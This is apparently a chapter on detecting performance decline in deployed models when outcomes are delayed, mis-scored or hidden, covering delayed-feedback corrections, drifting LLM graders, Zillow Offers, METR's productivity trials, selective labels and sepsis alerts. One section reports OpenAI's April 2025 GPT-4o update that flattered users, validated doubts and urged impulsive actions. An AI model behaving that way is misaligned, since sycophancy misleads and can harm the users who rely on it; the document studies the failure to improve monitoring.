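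Much of the later research on such corrections builds on Chapelle (2014), *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*. Chapelle was trying to predict conversions that could come up to a month after someone saw an ad, so he added a second model that estimates the delay. If a click has gone without a conversion for longer than the predicted delay, the advertiser can treat it as a failure. If less time has passed, the advertiser can't tell yet and can leave the click out of the training data.

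Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance that a conversion takes longer than t is e^(−λt) and the average delay is 1/λ. If p is the probability that a click eventually leads to a conversion, a click with no conversion after time t will still lead to one with probability

p e^(−λt) / (1 − p + p e^(−λt))

With p at 20% and an average delay of five days, this probability is 17% after one day and 1.2% after 15 days. The advertiser would be wrong to count a click as a failure after one day but fairly safe in doing so after 15.

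*Display advertising* (2017) lists the assumptions behind Chapelle's model. One is that the true probability of conversion stays fixed over time, but a monitoring team wants to detect changes in that probability. The team could instead estimate the delays from older, complete cases and then calculate a separate conversion rate for each week. Another assumption is that a conversion is never reversed, which doesn't hold for a shop that gives refunds.

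Later researchers dropped the exponential distribution. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) instead estimates the shape of the delays from the data, which matters because real delays can be irregular. For example, Yasui and colleagues found a 24-hour cycle in the Criteo data, since people browse more at certain times of day.

Yasui and colleagues' own method starts with old data, for which nearly all the outcomes are known. They pretend that recording stopped at an earlier deadline and train a model to predict which conversions would have been missing by then. They then give each recent conversion a weight of one divided by the probability that it would have arrived by now. In the fraud example, each June report would count as two. They developed the weights for training, but a monitoring team could also use them in a chart of results.

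Estimating F from the outcomes that arrive this month can give the wrong value. Suppose half of all purchases come in the same month as the click and half in the next. With steady traffic, half of the purchases in any month come from that month's clicks. If the number of clicks doubles this month, purchases from this month's clicks double immediately, but purchases from last month's clicks don't change, so two-thirds of this month's purchases come from this month's clicks. A team that took F to be two-thirds would underestimate the final number of purchases from this month's clicks by a quarter, and might conclude that its model had got worse.

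Li and colleagues correct for this using the number of conversions they would expect from each earlier period's clicks. In a live test on Kuaishou's ads, their full method increased conversions by 2.1%. This result supports using the method to choose ads, but a monitoring team would still need to test how soon it reveals a decline.

### Using an earlier event

A team that can't wait for the final outcome can track an intermediate event instead. *DMRL* (2026) describes research that uses early behaviour to estimate later results in advertising. In lending, the intermediate event can be the first missed payment.

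Suppose the first payment is due 30 days after the loan, 2% of borrowers normally miss it, and the rate rises to 4%. Each loan then provides an average of 0.0079 nats of evidence. With a false-alarm interval of 100,000 loans, the Lorden bound gives a detection delay of about 1,450 loans, or 15 days at 100 loans a day. With the 30-day wait and 10 days for confirmation, the lender could detect the problem in about 55 days instead of 395.

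However, the lender would be detecting a rise in early missed payments, which are a proxy for default. Some borrowers who miss the first payment catch up later. Other borrowers pay on time for a year, then lose their jobs and default. If the model got worse at identifying them, early missed payments would not reveal it.

### The same decline with four different delays

Lafrance and colleagues used a simulation to show how delays in outcomes affect detection. They used a survey about mental health among technology workers to train a model to predict which respondents had sought treatment. Then they built a simulator that generated artificial respondents with similar characteristics.

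In the simulator, people whose mental health interfered with their work were more likely to seek treatment. The researchers weakened this link to half its original strength in 20 equal steps. The mix of survey answers that the model received stayed the same, so this was concept drift, and monitoring the inputs gave no reliable warning. Each step covered 500 cases, or about 1.7 days at 300 cases a day, so the whole decline represented about 33 days.

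The outcome-based detector tracked precision, which is, of the people the model picked out, the share who had sought treatment. Precision started at 78%, and the detector raised an alarm when it had fallen by more than 5%, which the results show meant five percentage points. The last column below adds each delay to day 10, when precision first fell past that threshold.

| Outcome delay | First alarm in the simulation | Day when the first large fall becomes visible |
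|---|---|---|
| None | Step 6 | 10 |
| One week | Step 10 | 17 |
| One month | None | 40 |
| One year | None | 375 |

The one-month detector raised no alarm because the run ended a week too soon. By then the model had assessed about 10,000 people, but the detector had received outcomes only for the first few steps, when precision was still close to normal. A longer run would have given it the same evidence as the other detectors.

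The exact day of the first alarm means little. After the fall at step 6, precision recovered to about 75%, and the alarm based on immediate outcomes stopped until step 10. A sample of 500 cases contains roughly 270 people the model picks out, so chance alone typically moves precision by 2 or 3 percentage points. A more cautious team might have dismissed the first alarm and acted on the unbroken run of alarms that began at step 10, or at step 14 when outcomes arrived a week late.

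The simulation can isolate the effect of delay because the researchers know when the decline began and can apply different delays to the same data. It can't show how often such a decline happens in practice or how quickly it develops, since the researchers chose its speed. They also gave every case the same delay, so the results don't include the bias that arises when some outcomes arrive before others. They consider a one-year delay arguably the most realistic for mental health, but the simulation can't test this.

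### Zillow Offers

In 2018 the American property-listings company Zillow started Zillow Offers, which used algorithmic price forecasts to buy homes, renovate them and resell them. Zillow was expanding quickly, but it had to wait for a home's resale price to see whether it had paid too much. According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company concluded that it was too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead.

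In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). At that rate, selling the homes it bought that quarter would take more than nine months. So at the end of September, Zillow had no resale price for most of its recent purchases.

Zillow Group recognised a loss before those sales took place. In its third-quarter results, it reduced the stated value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. This comes to about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It had presumably already agreed to buy these homes, since it stopped signing new purchase contracts in October.

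The early estimate was somewhat too pessimistic, since Zillow Group later reported smaller fourth-quarter losses on its homes than it had expected. For all of 2021, it reported a loss of $650 million in its homes division before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other costs. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports $880M loss on failed home-flipping business* (2022) gives the total loss as more than $880 million. The costs excluded from the $650 million figure probably explain much of the difference.

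People disagreed about the cause. When Zillow stopped signing contracts in October 2021, it cited a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its workforce, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had been far more unpredictable than the company expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had blamed a labour shortage but had misread the pandemic housing market and overpaid.

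Both explanations can be partly right. A shortage of renovators delays resale, so the company learns the outcome later and is exposed to price changes for longer. The losses also reflect both forecast errors and management's decisions about how much to offer and how many homes to buy. A detection time can't be calculated from these figures because they don't show when the forecasts began to go wrong. But they do show how much the scale of buying mattered. At the same average loss per home, buying 1,000 homes in the third quarter would have cost Zillow about $31 million instead of $304 million.

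## Outcomes that are ambiguous or wrongly scored

Zillow had to wait for its resale prices, but once a house had sold, nobody could dispute the figure. A chatbot's answer to a legal question rarely has such a clear outcome. Usually a *grader* (a person or another AI model) scores the answer, and the monitoring team looks for changes in the scores.

Three problems can make these scores misleading. Experts may disagree about the right answer. The grader may score some answers wrongly even when experts agree. Or the score may measure something other than quality, such as whether users liked what they read. More data can make up for random scoring errors, but not for measuring the wrong thing.

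### When experts disagree

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of ten pairs of research reports written by AI systems. Any two experts agreed on a pair 58% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. A language model used as a grader agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time and matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the 68% is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%). When experts agree so little, no grader can agree with all of them, and a grader's error rate depends on which expert's judgment is treated as correct.

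A monitoring team can mistake a change of experts for a change in the AI system. If one expert rejects 10% of a chatbot's answers and her successor would reject 14% of the same answers, the rejection rate rises by four percentage points when the successor takes over. Training and written scoring rules can greatly reduce such differences. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined four sets of English school essays, each scored by two trained raters. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, even though they often disagreed about individual essays.

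The scoring scale can also affect how closely graders agree. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts and a GPT-4o grader judged whether rewritten eligibility criteria were equivalent to the reference versions. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a scale from 0 to 4, kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 between experts and was 0.69 between the grader and the experts. On a yes-or-no score, the grader's kappa was only 0.29, with a large margin of error. A yes-or-no score treats a near miss and a complete failure alike, so a monitor that uses one may also be slow to detect a gradual decline.

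### How scoring errors slow detection

Two numbers describe a grader that makes mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that it marks as bad, and *specificity* is the share of good outputs that it marks as good. The observed error rate is then

observed error rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relation for language models used as graders. The first term counts the bad outputs the grader catches, and the second counts the good ones it wrongly rejects.

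When the true error rate is 5%, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 rejects, on average, 4 of the 5 bad outputs in every 100 and 9.5 of the 95 good ones, so the observed error rate is 13.5%. If the true rate rises to 7%, the observed rate rises to 14.9%. The observed rise is 1.4 points instead of 2, and the false rejections add chance variation. By the Lorden bound, with a false-alarm interval of 100,000 outputs, the team needs about 14,100 scored outputs to detect the change, compared with about 3,060 if scoring were perfect.

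| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed error rate before and after | Outputs needed | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% to 7% | 3,060 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 5.9% to 7.5% | 5,700 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 14.5% to 16.3% | 9,100 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 13.5% to 14.9% | 14,100 | 14 |

When most outputs are good, wrongly rejecting good ones does more harm than missing bad ones. Raising specificity to 0.98 saves more time than making sensitivity perfect.

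All of these figures assume that the grader stays the same. If its specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.88 while the true error rate stays at 5%, the observed error rate rises by 1.9 points, to 15.4%. The real degradation raised it by only 1.4 points. A detector needs only about 7,700 outputs to detect the 1.9-point rise, so the team would get a false alarm in about half the time it would take to detect a real decline.

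A change in the grader can also hide a real decline in the system. If the true error rate rises from 5% to 7% while the grader's specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.915, the observed error rate stays at 13.5% and does not trigger an alarm.

### Language models as graders

Companies increasingly use language models as graders because experts are too slow and expensive to read every output. On some tasks, these graders agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 items, each scored by three people. The average kappa between two people was 0.80, and 27 models agreed with people at a comparable level, which placed them in the study's top tier.

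Graders do worse where the right answer depends on professional judgment. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four models with clinicians on 50 answers to medical questions that left out important information. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician. In 16 of the 17 disagreements counted for GPT-5.5, it accepted an answer that was rejected in the human reference. In terms of the formula, its sensitivity was low for the answers a safety team would most want to catch.

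In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders scored answers about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, they agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average. The humans' disagreement may partly explain the weak correlation, because an average of three scores that barely agree is a poor standard. Even so, agreement among model graders is not evidence that they are right.

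Graders also respond to features unrelated to quality. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models which of two answers was better and then swapped the order. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger graders in the study, changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases, and the small model Qwen3-1.7B did so in 32%. Adding harmless filler to an answer also affected the verdicts, again more often with weaker graders. If a chatbot's new version writes longer answers, as it may, this *verbosity bias* could raise its monitoring scores without any gain in quality.

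Asking the same grader several times doesn't remove such errors, because the grader tends to repeat them. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of five answers from Qwen3-1.7B, its accuracy on one test rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. The medical study also found that a larger panel of graders wasn't more valid.

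### When the grader changes

A grader that is always too strict can still reveal a change in the system it scores. But graders are also deployed AI systems, and when their developers update them, scores can shift even if the monitored system hasn't changed. Sunkavalli had 12 models score the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model scored 30 points above the human scores and the most severe scored 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation reflects roughly how well a grader ranks the essays, so a team that chose its grader by correlation alone would not see how severe it was.

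The study included five changes of version, and each of them shifted the average score by more than chance would explain.

| Change of grader | Change in average score for the same essays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would think that its pupils' writing had got much worse. Sunkavalli ran all the models through one cloud service, so some of the shifts could come from that service's software rather than the models, but the effect on the school would be the same.

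Newer graders aren't reliably stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three openly available models on proposals for machine-learning research. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma seemed stricter, but the difference was uncertain. The new Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, but almost none of this affected the score. A chart of its scores would look steady even if the proposals got worse. The scores didn't collapse in this way when the same new version graded code reviews, so a team has to test a new grader on the kind of material it will grade.

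### Separating grader drift from degradation

The simplest protection is to keep using one fixed version of the grader, with the same instructions and settings. A team can do this indefinitely with an open model whose files it stores, but with a hosted model it can do so only while the provider keeps that version available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after the provider classed it as a legacy model.

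A team can also keep a *reference set*, a fixed collection of outputs that experts have already scored, and have the current grader rescore it at regular intervals. Changes in the monitored system can't affect these old outputs, so if their scores change, the grader has changed. If only the scores of new outputs change, the system or its users have probably changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a sequential test and tries it on chatbot answers and text summaries that people had already rated. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. The test re-scored one of 200 reference items for every five new ones. When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the test detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 new items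 or slightly more. A conventional significance test, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed.

A stricter grader is harder to handle because it makes the system appear to get worse. The monitor may raise an alarm about the system before it has re-scored enough reference items to reveal the cause. When Li gave the grader stricter instructions, the method therefore waited for up to 300 more items before attributing the drop in scores to the system. It correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in every run on summaries. Another test used an artificial shift, a shorter wait and only 50 reference items, with one re-scored after every 20 new items. In that test, the method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

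If the system and the grader change at the same time, the method reports only that the grader has changed. The team then has to score the recent outputs again with a trustworthy grader to find out whether the system has also got worse.

The size of a reference set should depend on the smallest shift that matters. Re-scoring 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Shifts in right-or-wrong scores can be much harder to detect. If a grader's specificity falls from 0.90 to 0.88, it will wrongly reject only about four more outputs in a reference set of 200 good ones. A team could easily miss that difference if the grader's verdicts vary from run to run.

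The reference set should also resemble the real traffic. On the proposals that Zhang and Yang chose as reference items, the new Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations, but on the wider pool it was stricter by only 0.11.

Zhang and Yang recommend auditing about 200 grader calls before any grader upgrade. If the new grader is only stricter or more lenient, a formula can convert between the old and new scores. If it ranks outputs differently, no formula can restore the order, so the team has to score the old outputs again. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the team should not use it. Zhang and Yang set the audit's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the same thresholds gave the expected diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

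### Correcting the scores with a small expert sample

A team may need to know the true error rate as well as whether it has changed, for example after a change of grader. If experts score a sample of outputs that the grader has also scored, the team can estimate sensitivity and specificity and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

true error rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

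This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For an observed rate of 14.9%, it gives (0.149 − 0.1)/0.7, or 7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a GPT-5.4 grader that judged whether pairs of review items were similar. The researchers estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 pairs with known answers, then applied the correction to a collection of 65,704 pairs. They note that this assumes the same two values for the whole collection.

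The correction is sensitive to small mistakes in those values. If the team in the example estimated a specificity of 0.88 instead of 0.90, it would calculate a true error rate of 4.3% instead of 7%. Such a mistake is likely with a sample of 200 outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens with a weak grader.

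In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from having experts score only a sample of outputs. In one of their examples, it takes about 200 expert-scored outputs to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. They also show how to divide the sample between good and bad outputs. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity (the share of good outputs that the AI judge scores as good), so the experts should mainly score good outputs.

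*Prediction-powered inference* uses the expert sample differently. It starts with the error rate that the experts found in the sample and adjusts it if the sample appears easier or harder than the rest of the traffic:

estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in all traffic − grader's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the grader's scores predict the experts'. Suppose the experts reject 5% of the sample, while the grader rejects 12% of the sample and 13.5% of all traffic. The sample was probably a little easier than traffic overall. With the best weight for this grader, about 0.28, the estimate of the share of all traffic the experts would reject rises from 5% to 5.4%.

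The next table compares three ways of using 200 randomly chosen, expert-scored outputs when the true error rate is 5%. It gives the typical error from chance, in percentage points, assuming the grader has scored a very large amount of traffic.

| Method | Grader with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9 | Grader with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' scores alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
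| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.4 | 0.8 |

With the weaker grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than using the experts' scores alone, and prediction-powered inference is hardly better than that. With the better grader, prediction-powered inference almost halves the uncertainty.

Prediction-powered inference needs a sample that represents the traffic, though. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the mix of outputs has changed since experts scored the sample, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Prediction-powered inference would usually be better for a team that can get fresh expert scores every month, but a team that has to reuse an old sample might prefer Rogan–Gladen, provided it keeps checking the grader.

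Neither method makes individual scores reliable. In Sunkavalli's study, 100 human-scored essays were enough to correct almost all of the false 133-point decline between the two versions of Sonnet. But for Nova Lite, the same kind of correction still left 26% of essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600.

### Scores that measure something else

Such corrections are useless if the score barely responds to the fault. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI system from their own company, Lumivate, that takes food and drink orders by chat. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic check reported no failures, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. The system mishandled the customer's confirmation of an order in some conversations and got the contents of the cart wrong in others.

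The model that graded the conversations had flagged many of these faults. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a possible bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned confirmations or the cart. But it could score only whether the system understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised the service, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The automatic check did not use these scores. It reported a failure only if the software crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Its sensitivity to these faults was therefore zero and its specificity was 1, so the Rogan–Gladen denominator was zero and no correction was possible.

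### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly checking for sycophancy, and none of the pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions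 and launched the update.

User approval was a misleading measure because people often like agreeable answers, including bad ones. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. Because approval was part of both the training reward and what the A/B test measured, the test was poorly suited to detecting that the model had become too agreeable.

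The scoring-error formula shows how ratings can improve while answers get worse. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 40% of bad answers and 2% of good ones. If 5% of answers are bad, 3.9% of all answers get a thumbs-down. An update then raises the share of bad answers to 7% but makes them so flattering that users give a thumbs-down to only 15% of them. The overall thumbs-down rate falls to 2.9%. Because the update also changed how often users reject bad answers, a larger test would only make the team more confident that the system had improved.

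OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Over the next two days it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

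Detection took about three days from when the first users were exposed. OpenAI doesn't name a measurement that crossed a threshold. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) describes a huge public backlash. Ordinary users can recognise exaggerated flattery and post about it, but subtly worse medical advice would probably not have produced such a quick reaction.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the expert testers. Lambert is more sympathetic to the decision, because models often seem slightly strange before release and it is hard to tell what is wrong with them. OpenAI's account describes one case in which the testers' unease was justified, but not how often similar unease proved unfounded, so we can't tell from it how much weight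 such impressions deserve. Lambert also asks whether the new version might have been better for most conversations and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, an average over all users would have hidden the problem even with a better measure. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B results look good.

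### Self-reported benefit

Operators of coding tools sometimes ask users how much time the tool saves them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such estimates with measured times in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI for nearly all of them. When allowed AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

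Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers reported the time for each task themselves, and Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings of much of the work. So the developers could record how long a task took, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which they could not observe.

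The slowdown applies to a small group of experts using tools from early 2025 on projects they knew very well. METR (2025) considered this result much less robust than the finding that people are bad at estimating the speed-up from AI.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. As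 a tool becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, which makes its benefit harder to measure this way.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on users' estimates, which can be wrong. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said that AI made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. The first trial was running that month, and its developers were working more slowly with AI while believing that it made them faster. The survey estimate came from different people and concerned value rather than time, so the two results don't directly contradict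 each other. If users exaggerated by a constant amount, a team could still see a decline in later surveys, but neither the trials nor the survey tested whether users' estimates fall when a tool gets worse.

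## Outcomes that the system's own decisions hide or change

Loan defaults are easier to score than a chatbot's answers, but a lender cannot see whether the applicants its model rejected would have defaulted. In a hospital, a sepsis alert prompts treatment, which may prevent the outcome that would have proved the alert right. Waiting longer or collecting more cases will not solve either problem.

### Applicants whom a lender refuses

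Researchers use the term *selective labels* when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court wants to know whether a defendant would commit another offence before trial, but records show this only for defendants whom judges released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy calculated from the observed cases may therefore be too high, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

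Suppose a lender approves 800 applications a month and refuses 200. Most of the refused applicants are seasonal farm workers, and 60% of them would default if approved. Then the local farms start offering year-round contracts, and only 10% would default. The application form still asks only for an occupation, so the model keeps refusing them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 760 | 760 |
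| Approved and defaulted | 40 | 40 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 120 | 20 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 80 | 180 |
| Accuracy on approved loans | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on all applicants | 88% | 78% |

The lender can observe only the first two rows, which don't change. Each new outcome provides zero nats of evidence of the decline, so no detector could find it in these data. The lender knows only that its accuracy on all applicants is between 76%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 96%, if none would. Approval rates don't depend on outcomes, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) points out, but they don't change here either. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) similarly warns that a seemingly harmless shift among people with known outcomes can mask a serious decline for groups whose outcomes nobody records.

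Card customers eventually report much of the fraud that a bank's model missed, but an insurer has no such customer to report a false claim. If its investigators open the 100 claims with the highest scores each month and confirm fraud in 40, a new kind of fraud that gets low scores will leave both numbers unchanged. In medicine this problem is called *verification bias*, which statisticians described in 1983. Only patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a definitive diagnosis, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that the doctors' choice can depend on clinical information that the model doesn't have.

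### Random exceptions

One option is to estimate the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines using a second model to predict how refused applicants would have behaved, and how that model's errors distort the result. In the farm example, a second model trained on old repayment records would probably repeat the first one's mistake. Experts can also make the estimates. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach for predictions of neurological recovery. It applies the usual measures to patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' judgments of what would have happened to the others.

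A lender can get real outcomes for applicants it would normally refuse by approving a few of them at random. If it approves one in 20, it makes 10 such loans a month, and each represents 20 applicants. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $3,000, these loans lose about $16,000 a month while the refusals are sound, compared with a profit of $260,000 on the ordinary loans. After the farms change their contracts, refusing all 200 applicants means giving up about $30,000 a month in profit.

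If the lender accepts one false alarm per 1,000 exceptions, the Lorden bound implies that it needs about 13 exceptions to detect the fall in would-be defaults from 60% to 10%. Collecting them takes little more than a month, plus the usual wait to see who repays. Detecting a fall to 50% would take about 340 exceptions, or nearly three years. The lender would lose less money if it made exceptions more often among applicants who narrowly missed approval, but it would then be slower to notice a fault among those with the worst scores.

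### A correct alert that looks false

In septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection makes the patient's blood pressure dangerously low. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts low blood pressure within the next six hours. Clinicians who see a high score give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the records contain a high-risk prediction that didn't come true.

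Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients each month would go into shock without early treatment. The model raises 150 alerts, 80 of them for these patients. In each cell of the table, the first number is the result if nobody acts on the alerts, and the second is the result if early treatment prevents 90% of the shocks the model predicted.

| | Septic shock | No septic shock |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 → 8 | 70 → 142 |
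| No alert | 20 → 20 | 830 → 830 |

The *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts followed by shock, falls from 53% to 5%. Sensitivity, here the share of shocks that followed an alert, falls from 80% to 29%. If treatment prevented only half of the predicted shocks, the positive predictive value would be 27% and sensitivity 67%. The model therefore appears to perform worse when treatment prevents more of the shocks it predicts, even though the model itself has not changed.

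Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took patient records and the predictions of a published hospital model, then simulated extra treatment for patients with alerts. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions hadn't changed. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC can fall below that because treatment prevents bad outcomes among patients with high scores but not among those with low scores.

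Treatment can also hide a real decline. Suppose the hospital's model gets worse and only 50 of its 150 alerts are for patients who would go into shock without early treatment. Staff begin to distrust the alerts and act on fewer of them, so early treatment prevents 84% of these shocks instead of 90%. Eight patients with alerts still go into shock, so the measured positive predictive value stays at 5%.

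The decline does show up among patients without an alert, where the number of shocks rises from 20 to 50. The *negative predictive value*, the share of these patients who stay well, falls from 98% to 94%. Ansari and colleagues show that treatment doesn't bias this measure as long as the model influences care only through its alerts.

### An alert that helps to create the diagnosis

If the outcome is a diagnosis, the bias can go the other way. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. But a case counted as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture of a body fluid and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which helps the alert count as correct.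 Patients with sepsis whom nobody treated didn't count as cases.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed in line with historical rates after the new version arrived. However, all four systems had previously used alerts from the first version, so the historical rates may contain the same bias.

A hospital could avoid both problems by monitoring deaths instead, but deaths also depend on staffing, the season, how sick the patients are and whether staff act on the alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, when staff confirmed a patient's sepsis alert within three hours. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias, because staff may respond faster when patients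 are more obviously ill or shifts are better staffed.

### Correcting for the treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose a formula for recovering the positive predictive value that the model would have had if nobody had acted on it:

corrected value = observed value − (model's effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes / share of patients with an alert)

In the sepsis example, 15% of patients had an alert, and the alerts reduced the overall rate of shock by 7.2 percentage points, from 10% to 2.8%. The corrected value is 5.3% + 7.2%/15%, or 53%.

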